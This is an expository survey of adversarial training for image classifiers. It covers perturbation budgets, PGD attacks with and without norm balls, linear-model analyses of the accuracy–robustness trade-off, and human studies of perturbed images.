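# Small Fixed Budgets and Unconstrained Perturbations in Adversarial Training

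## Perturbation budgets and how adversarial training uses them

Adversarial training trains a machine learning model on inputs altered to make it fail. An attack algorithm uses the model's gradients to compute a change to an image that raises the model's error. The altered image then goes into the training data, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Researchers developed the method to make image classifiers harder to fool, and some now use it to train models that generate images. Almost all the evidence comes from image models.

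The change an attack adds to an input is the perturbation, and the largest perturbation the designer allows is the budget, written ε. Budgets vary widely, even within one model. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, trained a single network on two losses at once. One loss trained it to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5. The other trained it to generate such images, with no limit on the perturbation's length. The two settings conflict less than they appear to, because the two losses attach different labels to the altered image.

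### The min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong even though it is very close to an ordinary one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) give the usual formal definition in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for robust classifiers. For an image x with correct label y, a perturbation δ succeeds if it belongs to a set of allowed perturbations and the classifier's top-scoring class for x + δ is not y. The allowed set is nearly always a norm ball, which contains every δ whose size is at most ε.

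Two norms are common for measuring the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L on the data small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss anywhere in the ball around it:

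$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Training seeks the outer minimum by using an attack to approximate the inner maximum. Each round takes a batch of labelled images, attacks them using the current weights, and then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem supports this shortcut: for a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Real networks are not smooth in the required sense, and no attack finds the exact maximum, so the support for the procedure is mostly empirical. For example, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

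The y in the formula is the label of the image before the attack, so ε can't be too large. An attack that may change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, as Mądry and colleagues point out, and no classifier can then recover the label. The benchmark of Croce and colleagues therefore uses budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball.

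### Attack steps with and without a ball

Computing the inner maximum exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name stuck, although the attack climbs the loss). It starts at the image or at a random point near it and takes T steps of size η. If a step lands outside the ball, a projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside:

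$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\left(x_t + \eta\, u_t\right) \qquad \text{(with a ball)}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, u_t \qquad \text{(without a ball)}$$

Here u is the direction of the step. For an ℓ2 attack, it is the gradient divided by its length, so every step has length η before projection. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by η.

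The second formula produces an unconstrained perturbation, and it is the one that Yin and colleagues used for their generative loss. "Unconstrained" oversells it a little. The total displacement is a sum of T steps, and by the triangle inequality a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together:

$$\|x_T - x_0\|_2 = \Big\|\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta\, u_t\Big\|_2 \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta\, \|u_t\|_2 = T\eta$$

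The product T·η is the path length. The image ends up that far from its starting point only if every step points in the same direction; if the gradient changes direction between steps, it ends up closer. Clipping pixel values to their valid range does not raise this limit, because clipping never lengthens a step.

For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues allowed up to 40 steps of size 0.1 in the generative attack, so it could move an image an L2 distance of at most 4.0. That is eight times the radius of the ball in their classification loss, but small compared with the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, each from 0 to 1, so that distance is √3072 ≈ 55.4. Without a ball, the number of steps times the step size acts as the budget.

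With a ball, doubling the steps leaves the limit at ε. Designers normally choose a path somewhat longer than the radius, so that the attack can reach the edge and still have steps left for moving along it. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained classifiers on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with three steps of size 2ε/3. Their path was 2ε, the full diameter of the ball. Other published settings are similar:

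| Training setup | Norm and radius | Steps × size | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST (handwritten digits) | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 40 × 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7 × 2/255 | 14/255 |
| Salman and colleagues, ImageNet | ℓ2, 3.0 | 3 × 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10, classification loss | ℓ2, 0.5 | 10 × 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10, generative loss | no ball | up to 40 × 0.1 | up to 4.0 |

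Within a fixed perturbation budget, extra attack steps only search the same region more thoroughly. Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 8/255 and found 50.0% accuracy against a 7-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a longer search would seldom have found a much higher loss, though it doesn't rule out rare, isolated failures.

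Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, likewise found that the loss levels off after a few iterations, and they call the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength. That warning applies to attacks confined to a ball, but not to attacks without one, where the number of steps helps determine how far the image can move.

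### The usual budgets and their scale

The conventional budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and Croce and colleagues fixed both in their benchmark. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the ℓ∞ budget lets each value change by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range.

For ImageNet, the benchmark uses an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The ℓ2 radius is less standardized, though 3 is common. Salman and colleagues trained models at nine radii from 0.01 to 5 and described their ε = 3 models as highly robust. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) examined public models with an ℓ2 radius of 3, and Yin and colleagues also test at 3. But Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) evaluate at 2 in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*.

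ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets cannot be compared directly because the two balls have different shapes, and at the CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, neither ball contains the other. An ℓ∞ attack can change all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255, which gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attack can shift a single pixel value by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits.

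ℓ2 numbers also grow with the size of the image. A radius of 3.0 on ImageNet looks six times as generous as 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, though, and an ℓ2 perturbation of 3.0 spread evenly over them changes each by about 2/255. The same calculation for 0.5 on CIFAR-10 gives about 2.3/255. Per pixel value, the two budgets are nearly the same.

Robustness to attacks in one norm also poorly predicts robustness to other attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) reports that classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks did not generalise to different kinds of attack, and that ℓ2 training gave more robustness across its test suite.

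Not everyone accepts that the standard budgets are small. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms identify the attacked images almost perfectly. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark as a model of a real attacker, who would presumably want to avoid detection. It is a weaker objection to 8/255 as a training budget, because training needs the correct label to survive the perturbation, and an image of a frog that software easily flags can still clearly show a frog.

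Norm balls are a convenient choice of perturbation set. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note that researchers have also studied rotations, translations and smooth deformations, and that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain. The term "unrestricted adversarial examples" refers to attacks that are not defined by small norms, whether or not they use PGD, which is a different idea from unconstrained perturbations.

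### Two ways of labelling an altered image

Adversarial training of a classifier starts from a labelled image and keeps the label when the image is altered. Given a picture of a frog, the attack searches the ε-ball around it for the version that the network is most likely to misclassify, and training then pushes the network to classify that version as a frog. The budget ε limits the alteration so that the label stays correct. If ε is too large, some of the altered images are no longer recognisable as frogs, and the network learns from wrong labels.

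The generative method starts from an out-of-distribution image, such as a photograph from an unrelated collection. The attack alters the image to raise the network's score as far as it can within the available steps, and training then labels the result "not data". The original image had no class label to preserve, so its label does not become wrong at a particular radius, as the frog's does. The "not data" label becomes doubtful only when the attack works so well that the result could pass for a real example.

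The score in question is an energy, which is low where the network treats an input as likely data. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read one off any ordinary classifier. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits f(x)[y] into class probabilities. The energy is minus the log-sum-exp of the same logits:

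$$E(x) = -\log \sum_y \exp\big(f(x)[y]\big)$$

The model's probability density for x is then proportional to exp(−E(x)), with a normalising constant that nobody can compute in practice. Suppose a two-class network gives an image the logits 3 and 1. The class probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the energy is about −3.13. Adding 5 to both logits lowers the energy to about −8.13 but doesn't change the probabilities. Because the shift doesn't affect the ordinary classification loss, a generative loss can use it to encode whether the input looks like data. This is why one network can be trained with both losses.

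Yin and colleagues pass −E(x) through a logistic function to get a number between 0 and 1, and train the network to push this number towards 1 for real images and towards 0 for attacked outside images. The attack increases −E(x), so it moves an outside image towards what the network currently scores as real.

The labelling rule and the ball are separate choices. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) describes a system with one binary classifier per class, each trained to tell real images of its class from altered images outside that class. The system follows the "not data" rule but keeps the attack inside an ℓ2 ball around each outside image. The ball limits how much the attack can change the image, but there is no original class label to preserve.

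### Measuring the results

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation within a stated budget, and it means little without the norm and ε. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under the 20-step attack. By 2021, the top entry on the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues had reached 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy at the same budget.

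Nobody can test every perturbation in a ball, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to reduce this problem. It runs four attacks in turn: two versions of PGD with different losses, which start with a step size of 2ε and halve it when progress stalls; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer; and Square Attack, which queries the model without using its gradients. An image counts as robust if all four fail. They tested more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, with drops of more than 10% for 13 models.

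Researchers usually evaluate generated images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which estimates how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. Yin and colleagues compute it between 50,000 generated images, split equally among the classes, and the full training set. FID compares whole sets, so it can't measure whether any particular image is convincing.

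## A linear classifier in which the effect of the budget can be calculated

For a linear classifier on normally distributed data, short formulas give both the worst perturbation in a ball and the best robust classifier. They make it easy to see what the classifier loses as the budget grows.

### How an attack lowers the margin

The example has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of numbers, or features. In class y, feature i follows a normal distribution with mean yμᵢ and standard deviation σ, independently of the other features, so x ~ N(yμ, σ²I). The larger |μᵢ| is, the better feature i separates the classes by itself.

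A linear classifier gives each feature a weight wᵢ and predicts the sign of the weighted sum w·x. Its margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y times the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attack pick each δᵢ separately between −ε and ε, so its best choice is −yε·sign(wᵢ), and each feature then costs the classifier ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the features gives

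$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,w\cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Before the attack, the margin is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

with Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting ε = 0 gives clean accuracy.

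Which weights make this largest? A weight whose sign disagrees with μᵢ only does harm, so the numerator becomes the sum of |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε). Any feature with |μᵢ| below ε now counts against the classifier, and its best weight is zero. For the remaining features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the ratio peaks when |wᵢ| is proportional to |μᵢ| − ε:

$$w^*_i = \operatorname{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\;0)$$

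This operation, which statisticians call soft-thresholding, shrinks every coordinate towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. If at least one coordinate remains nonzero, the resulting robust accuracy is Φ(‖w*‖₂/σ).

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Suppose σ = 1, one feature has mean 1, and a hundred others have mean 0.2. The strong feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy. The weak ones are nearly useless individually, but together they give 97.7%. With no attack, the best weights equal the means. The vector of means has length √(1 + 100 × 0.04) = √5 ≈ 2.24, so the accuracy is Φ(2.24), or about 98.7%.

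At ε = 0.1, the strong weight shrinks to 0.9 and each weak weight to 0.1. The length of w* is √(0.81 + 1) ≈ 1.35, so robust accuracy is Φ(1.35), or 91.1%. Clean accuracy is Φ(2.9/1.35), or 98.4%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below. The last column shows the accuracy of the undefended classifier, which keeps its weights from ε = 0, under attack at each row's budget.

| Budget ε | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε | Undefended, attacked at ε |
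|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 98.4% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 97.0% | 83.8% | 79.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 64.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.0% |

These budgets are in standard deviations of a feature, so 0.1 here is not comparable with a pixel budget such as 8/255.

Compared with the undefended classifier, a budget of 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.8 points.

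Most of the loss in clean accuracy occurs as the training budget rises from 0.15 to 0.2. At 0.2 the classifier drops all hundred weak features, which together had predicted the class better than the strong one. Compared with the undefended classifier, it loses 14.6 points of clean accuracy and gains 14.8 points of robust accuracy, so its overall accuracy is higher only if about half of all inputs or more are attacked. A classifier trained at 0.1 keeps its 98.4% clean accuracy and still scores 70.4% when attacked at 0.2.

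For ε from 0.2 to just below 1, the trained classifier relies on the strong feature alone and its predictions don't change, so robust accuracy falls only because the attack gets stronger. The undefended classifier's robust accuracy drops below 50% at about ε = 0.24, where the attack outweighs the combined evidence of all 101 features. At ε = 1 the attack can move the mean of every feature to zero in both classes, which makes the classes indistinguishable.

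### A ceiling for every classifier

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that no classifier, including a deep network, can outperform the best linear classifier on this data.

Their argument starts from pairs of inputs, one from each class. If the attack can turn both inputs into the same point, no classifier can get both right. Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best matching between two distributions, can be used to pair the two classes so that the attack can merge as many pairs as possible. If C is the fraction of pairs in that matching that the attack can't merge, the lowest error any classifier can reach is (1 − C)/2.

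A simple attack is enough to achieve the bound for the Gaussian classes. It does not depend on the classifier, and it shifts every input towards the other class by ε in each feature, or by |μᵢ| if that is smaller. The shifted classes have means ±w*, and the best possible accuracy on them is Φ(‖w*‖₂/σ), which the soft-thresholded classifier attains. So no model in the example can exceed 91.1% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.1. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to derive lower bounds on the error under attack.

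The conflict between clean and robust accuracy depends on the norm. An ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂, and robust accuracy becomes Φ((w·μ/‖w‖₂ − ε)/σ). The same ε is subtracted from every classifier's normalized margin, so the best weights are still μ at any budget. In the example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 gives 95.9% robust accuracy with no change to the classifier and no loss of clean accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attack and the geometry of the data. An ℓ∞ attack can erase a hundred small differences at once, while an ℓ2 attack has to divide its budget among them.

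The ℓ2 result needs balanced classes, though. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, showed that with unequal classes no classifier can have both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy. One of their examples puts each class mean one standard deviation from the midpoint, gives the rarer class 20% of the inputs, and sets ε = 0.5. Their formulas then give these figures:

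| | Best clean classifier | Best robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Unaltered rare-class inputs classified correctly | 62% | 35% |

The overall accuracies move by only two or three points, but the rare class takes nearly all the damage. The robust optimum shifts the boundary away from the common class, where most of the inputs near it lie. (Always guessing the common class would score 80% on both measures, so the robust classifier's advantage under attack is thin.)

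When three classes lie along a line, the optimal robust classifier may never predict the middle one. If a decision region is narrower than 2ε, a perturbation can push any input out of it, so the classifier does better under attack by assigning that region to a neighbouring class. Dobriban and colleagues found that a slight change in the class proportions can therefore make the optimal decision boundaries jump.

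### A harsher conflict

In the example with 101 features, the undefended classifier is still somewhat robust at ε = 0.2. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution in which any classifier with high clean accuracy has almost no robustness. One feature equals the correct label y, which is +1 or −1, in 95% of inputs and the wrong label in the other 5%. The remaining features are normal with standard deviation 1 and a tiny mean, ηy.

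With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their average predicts the class with 99.9% accuracy. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.06 barely changes the strong feature, but it moves each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the accuracy of the average to 0.1%.

No classifier can avoid this, however much data it has. To correctly classify an unaltered input whose strong feature is wrong, a model must rely on the weak features over the strong one. Suppose the attack then reverses the weak features of an input from the other class whose strong feature is right. The two inputs are now identical, so the model gives them the same label, which is wrong for the attacked input. Inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as inputs with a wrong one (95% against 5%), so each gain in clean accuracy made this way lowers robust accuracy by 19 times as much. Tsipras and colleagues prove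 that robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error rate, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

For a linear classifier with a standard loss, they also prove that adversarial training finds the alternative, which puts zero weight on every weak feature and has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. This distribution is an extreme case, since its only robust feature can give at most 95% accuracy. But it shows that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can come from the data, in which case no better training method will remove it.

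### Learning from a limited number of examples

The calculations so far assume that the classifier uses the exact value of μ. In practice, a classifier estimates μ from examples, and small budgets can then have different effects.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied linear models that predict a number instead of a class. With weights β, an ℓ∞ attack adds ε‖β‖₁ to the absolute error on every example, and the training loss becomes

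$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i - x_i\cdot\beta| + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_1\big)^2$$

This is close to the Lasso, a standard method that adds a multiple of ‖β‖₁ to the ordinary squared error. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the two methods gave almost the same weights over the whole range of settings. Both set some weights exactly to zero, as soft-thresholding does.

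The resemblance no longer holds when there are more features than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and Ribeiro and colleagues prove that every positive budget up to a threshold gives the same solution, the perfect fit with the smallest ‖β‖₁. Above the threshold the model abruptly stops fitting the data exactly, and at a large enough budget all its weights are zero.

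A single training example shows why the change is abrupt. Let the target be 1, let the input x have Euclidean length 1, and use an ℓ2 attack. The best weights are some multiple αx of the input, and the attacked error is |1 − α| + ε|α|. The minimum is at α = 1, a perfect fit, when ε is below 1, and at α = 0 when ε is above 1. At ε = 1, every α from 0 to 1 gives the same error, so a partial fit is never the unique best choice.

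So doubling a small budget may change nothing, whereas in the 101-feature example every increase up to 0.2 changed the balance between strong and weak features. Ribeiro and colleagues also found in experiments that the best training budget was not always the same as the test budget.

Robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. For Gaussian classes with little noise, a single example can be enough to build an accurate ordinary classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues restate a result by Schmidt and colleagues that the number of examples needed for a robust classifier grows roughly in proportion to the number of features times ε², where ε is measured in standard deviations.

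Tsipras and colleagues trained neural networks on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on MNIST. With more examples, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss. They attribute this to the altered images acting as extra training data, which matters less once there is enough real data.

Dobriban and colleagues cite earlier analyses of linear models which concluded that more data may widen the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. Robust accuracy on new data can still improve while the gap widens. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) addresses a more troubling possibility, that adversarial training lowers robust accuracy itself. This can't happen in the exact Gaussian calculation, where soft-thresholding gives the highest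 robust accuracy by construction. It would require a departure from that ideal, such as too few examples or a training attack that differs from the test attack.

### From the linear model to image networks

Some of this carries over to real images, at least for linear classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear models to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation was below a cutoff. The cutoff depended on ε, much as soft-thresholding predicts. Ordinary training on just a few of the most strongly correlated pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training.

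Deep networks also lose clean accuracy as the training budget grows, but the cause may differ from the one in the Gaussian model, where the classes overlap and some errors are unavoidable at any budget. Bhagoji and colleagues applied their bound to image data, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes (cats and horses, for CIFAR-10). Under ℓ∞ budgets, the classes were so well separated that the bound ruled out very little. Under ℓ2 budgets, trained networks fell short of the best performance the bound allows, and the gap grew with the budget. Beyond a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training no longer converged, even though the bound still allowed a classifier much better than chance.

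The true limit is probably somewhat tighter, because a larger sample would contain more pairs of similar images from opposite classes. Still, the result suggests that overlap between the classes accounts for only part of the accuracy that robust image classifiers lose. Tsipras and colleagues allow for this, noting that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a dataset, current models might still rely on fragile features and lose accuracy when training removes those features.

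A linear classifier is also limited to reweighting pixels, while a deep network computes new features from them and might find robust ones that no single pixel provides. The soft-threshold formula cannot represent those new features.

The linear model is also unsuitable for studying the effect of the number of attack steps. Its worst perturbation is the same for every input in a class, and one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign finds it exactly. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image is perturbed, so a single step can miss the worst perturbation.

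Finally, the whole calculation assumes that an altered input keeps its class label, and labelling it "not data" leads to a different optimum.

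## Human judgments of images perturbed at small and large budgets

The assumption that perturbations within the budget never change an image's class usually rests on human vision. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) treats human vision as proof that highly robust classifiers are possible, because small perturbations don't affect what people see. Several groups have tested this by showing people perturbed images, and at some commonly used budgets, people change their answers.

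### Two ways for a classifier and people to disagree

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of failure. Both involve adding a perturbation no larger than ε to an image that the classifier gets right. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes although people still see the original class. In an invariance-based example, people see a different class but the classifier's answer stays the same.

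Standard robust accuracy cannot detect invariance-based examples because it compares the classifier's answer with the original label. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5 and the classifier still answers 3, the metric counts the answer as correct.

For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people see another class. Training at a budget below ε*(x) leaves the classifier exposed to larger perturbations that people would ignore, while training above it teaches the classifier to give the old label to images that have changed class. Reducing one kind of failure can therefore increase the other. A budget could avoid both only if every harmless perturbation were smaller than every class-changing one, which is not the case under the usual norms. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation of ℓ2 length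 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

### Handwritten digits with changed labels

Tramèr and colleagues perturbed MNIST digits at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 to find out how often labels change inside the ball. Their program took training digits from other classes and slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized them without changing their class. It then picked a transformed digit close to the original and moved the original's pixel values towards it as far as the budget allowed. A budget of 0.3 is enough to add a dark grey stroke to a black background or fade a white stroke to light grey. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Neither procedure used the classifiers under test, so the researchers could test all of them on the same digits.

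Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A digit counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new class. At a budget of 0.3, 21% of the digits altered automatically and 26% of those altered by hand counted as changed. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. None of the unaltered digits counted as changed. In a separate test that limited the number of altered pixels, 55% of digits changed class, with an average of about 26 of 784 pixels altered.

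An undefended network matched people's new label on 33% of the automated digits that had changed at 0.3. A network adversarially trained at 0.3 matched none of them, although its robust accuracy at that budget was 92% by the standard measure. Those percentages rest on only about 20 digits, but a stronger kind of defence did just as badly on the handmade digits. Zhang and colleagues had certified a classifier at 0.4, proving for 87% of test digits that no perturbation within that budget would change its correct answer. It matched people's labels on 12% of the handmade digits. On all 100 automated digits at 0.4, it matched the original label 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time. The proof is sound, but for many perturbed digits it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

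Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose from 0 to 0.4, and even networks adversarially trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than the undefended network did. Rotating and shifting the training digits before attacking them improved agreement, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

A classifier can ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but doesn't define the class. Suppose people decide the class from the sign of one feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class in 99% of the dataset. An attack with a budget of 0.99 can move the first feature from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes the class. It can only lower the second feature from 1 to 0.01, so its sign stays the same.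 A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has 99% robust accuracy by the dataset's labels, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the attack changes the class. The number of bright pixels may be such a feature in MNIST, because it is fairly predictive of an 8 and withstands perturbations of 0.4.

### CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255

The MNIST budgets are about ten times as large as the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, but people misread some images at 8/255 too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier with 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time. AutoAttack fooled it on the remaining 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions of those images and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. The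 three people then labelled the clean versions, and their accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the clean ones.

Bartoldson and colleagues called a perturbed image valid if two of the four labellers named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 28% of the successful attacks and 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. These "deceptive" images clearly showed another class, while the rest were ambiguous.

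People would average 90.46% accuracy on the full attacked test set, under the untested assumption that they could correctly label all 7,371 images the classifier got right. This is close to the plateau of about 90% that the same researchers predict for adversarially trained networks with unlimited compute and data. Removing the invalid images raises the estimate for people to 96.46% and the classifier's accuracy to 79.49%.

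The 90.46% ceiling is a rough estimate from three people who knew the dataset, and the attack caused only part of the shortfall from 100%. They got between 85% and 89% of the clean versions right, depending on whether the 25% drop is relative or in percentage points, so they would have lost three or four of the 9.5 missing points without any attack. The attack also targeted the network, and one that targeted people directly might have fooled them more often.

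A network can also score above the ceiling by giving the original label to images that people now classify differently. On a deceptive image, that would be an invariance-based error, but the benchmark would count it as a success.

Later evidence at this budget is more limited. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports, as an informal observation, that successful attacks at 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people viewed larger photographs of birds. An image at 8/255 served as the example of a highly perturbed one. Participants judged only whether each photograph was perturbed, not which bird it showed.

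### Photographs attacked at larger ℓ2 budgets

The effect of a perturbation on people depends heavily on which network the attack used. For *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants viewed photographs for 200 milliseconds each and assigned each one to one of nine animal categories. The researchers computed the perturbations with PGD on four versions of the same network: a standard one and three adversarially trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

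About 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category when the perturbations had a budget of 30 and came from the network trained at a budget of 3. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had almost no effect on people, and blending in part of a photograph from the target category had almost none either. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing probably doesn't explain it.

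A budget of 30 is ten times the common ImageNet training radius of 3, but small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. Even with the most effective network, people chose the target category more than 10% of the time only once the budget reached about 9, so these results give little reason to doubt the labels within a radius of 3. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle perturbations can also influence people's judgments, but a shift in judgment is a weaker effect than a change of category.

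Early in adversarial training, the network is not yet robust, and attacks on it probably leave most images still fitting their labels. As the network becomes more robust, attacks with the same budget may start to produce images that no longer fit. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step training attack on a CIFAR-10 image of a horse produced an image that could pass for either a horse or a dog.

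### Agreement with people outside the ball

If a robust network's perturbations can change what people see, its class boundaries might resemble people's more generally. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four ImageNet classifiers trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers labeled differently, without limiting the pictures' distance from any photograph. Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' labels, with ten judging each picture.

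On pictures designed to make two of the classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants agreed 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' low figures are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because one classifier of the pair must agree with the person on every picture and the other must disagree, so the average for the four must be 50%. The result shows that none of the four was closer to people than the others.

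Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer comparison because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were selected to be difficult for similar classifiers, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

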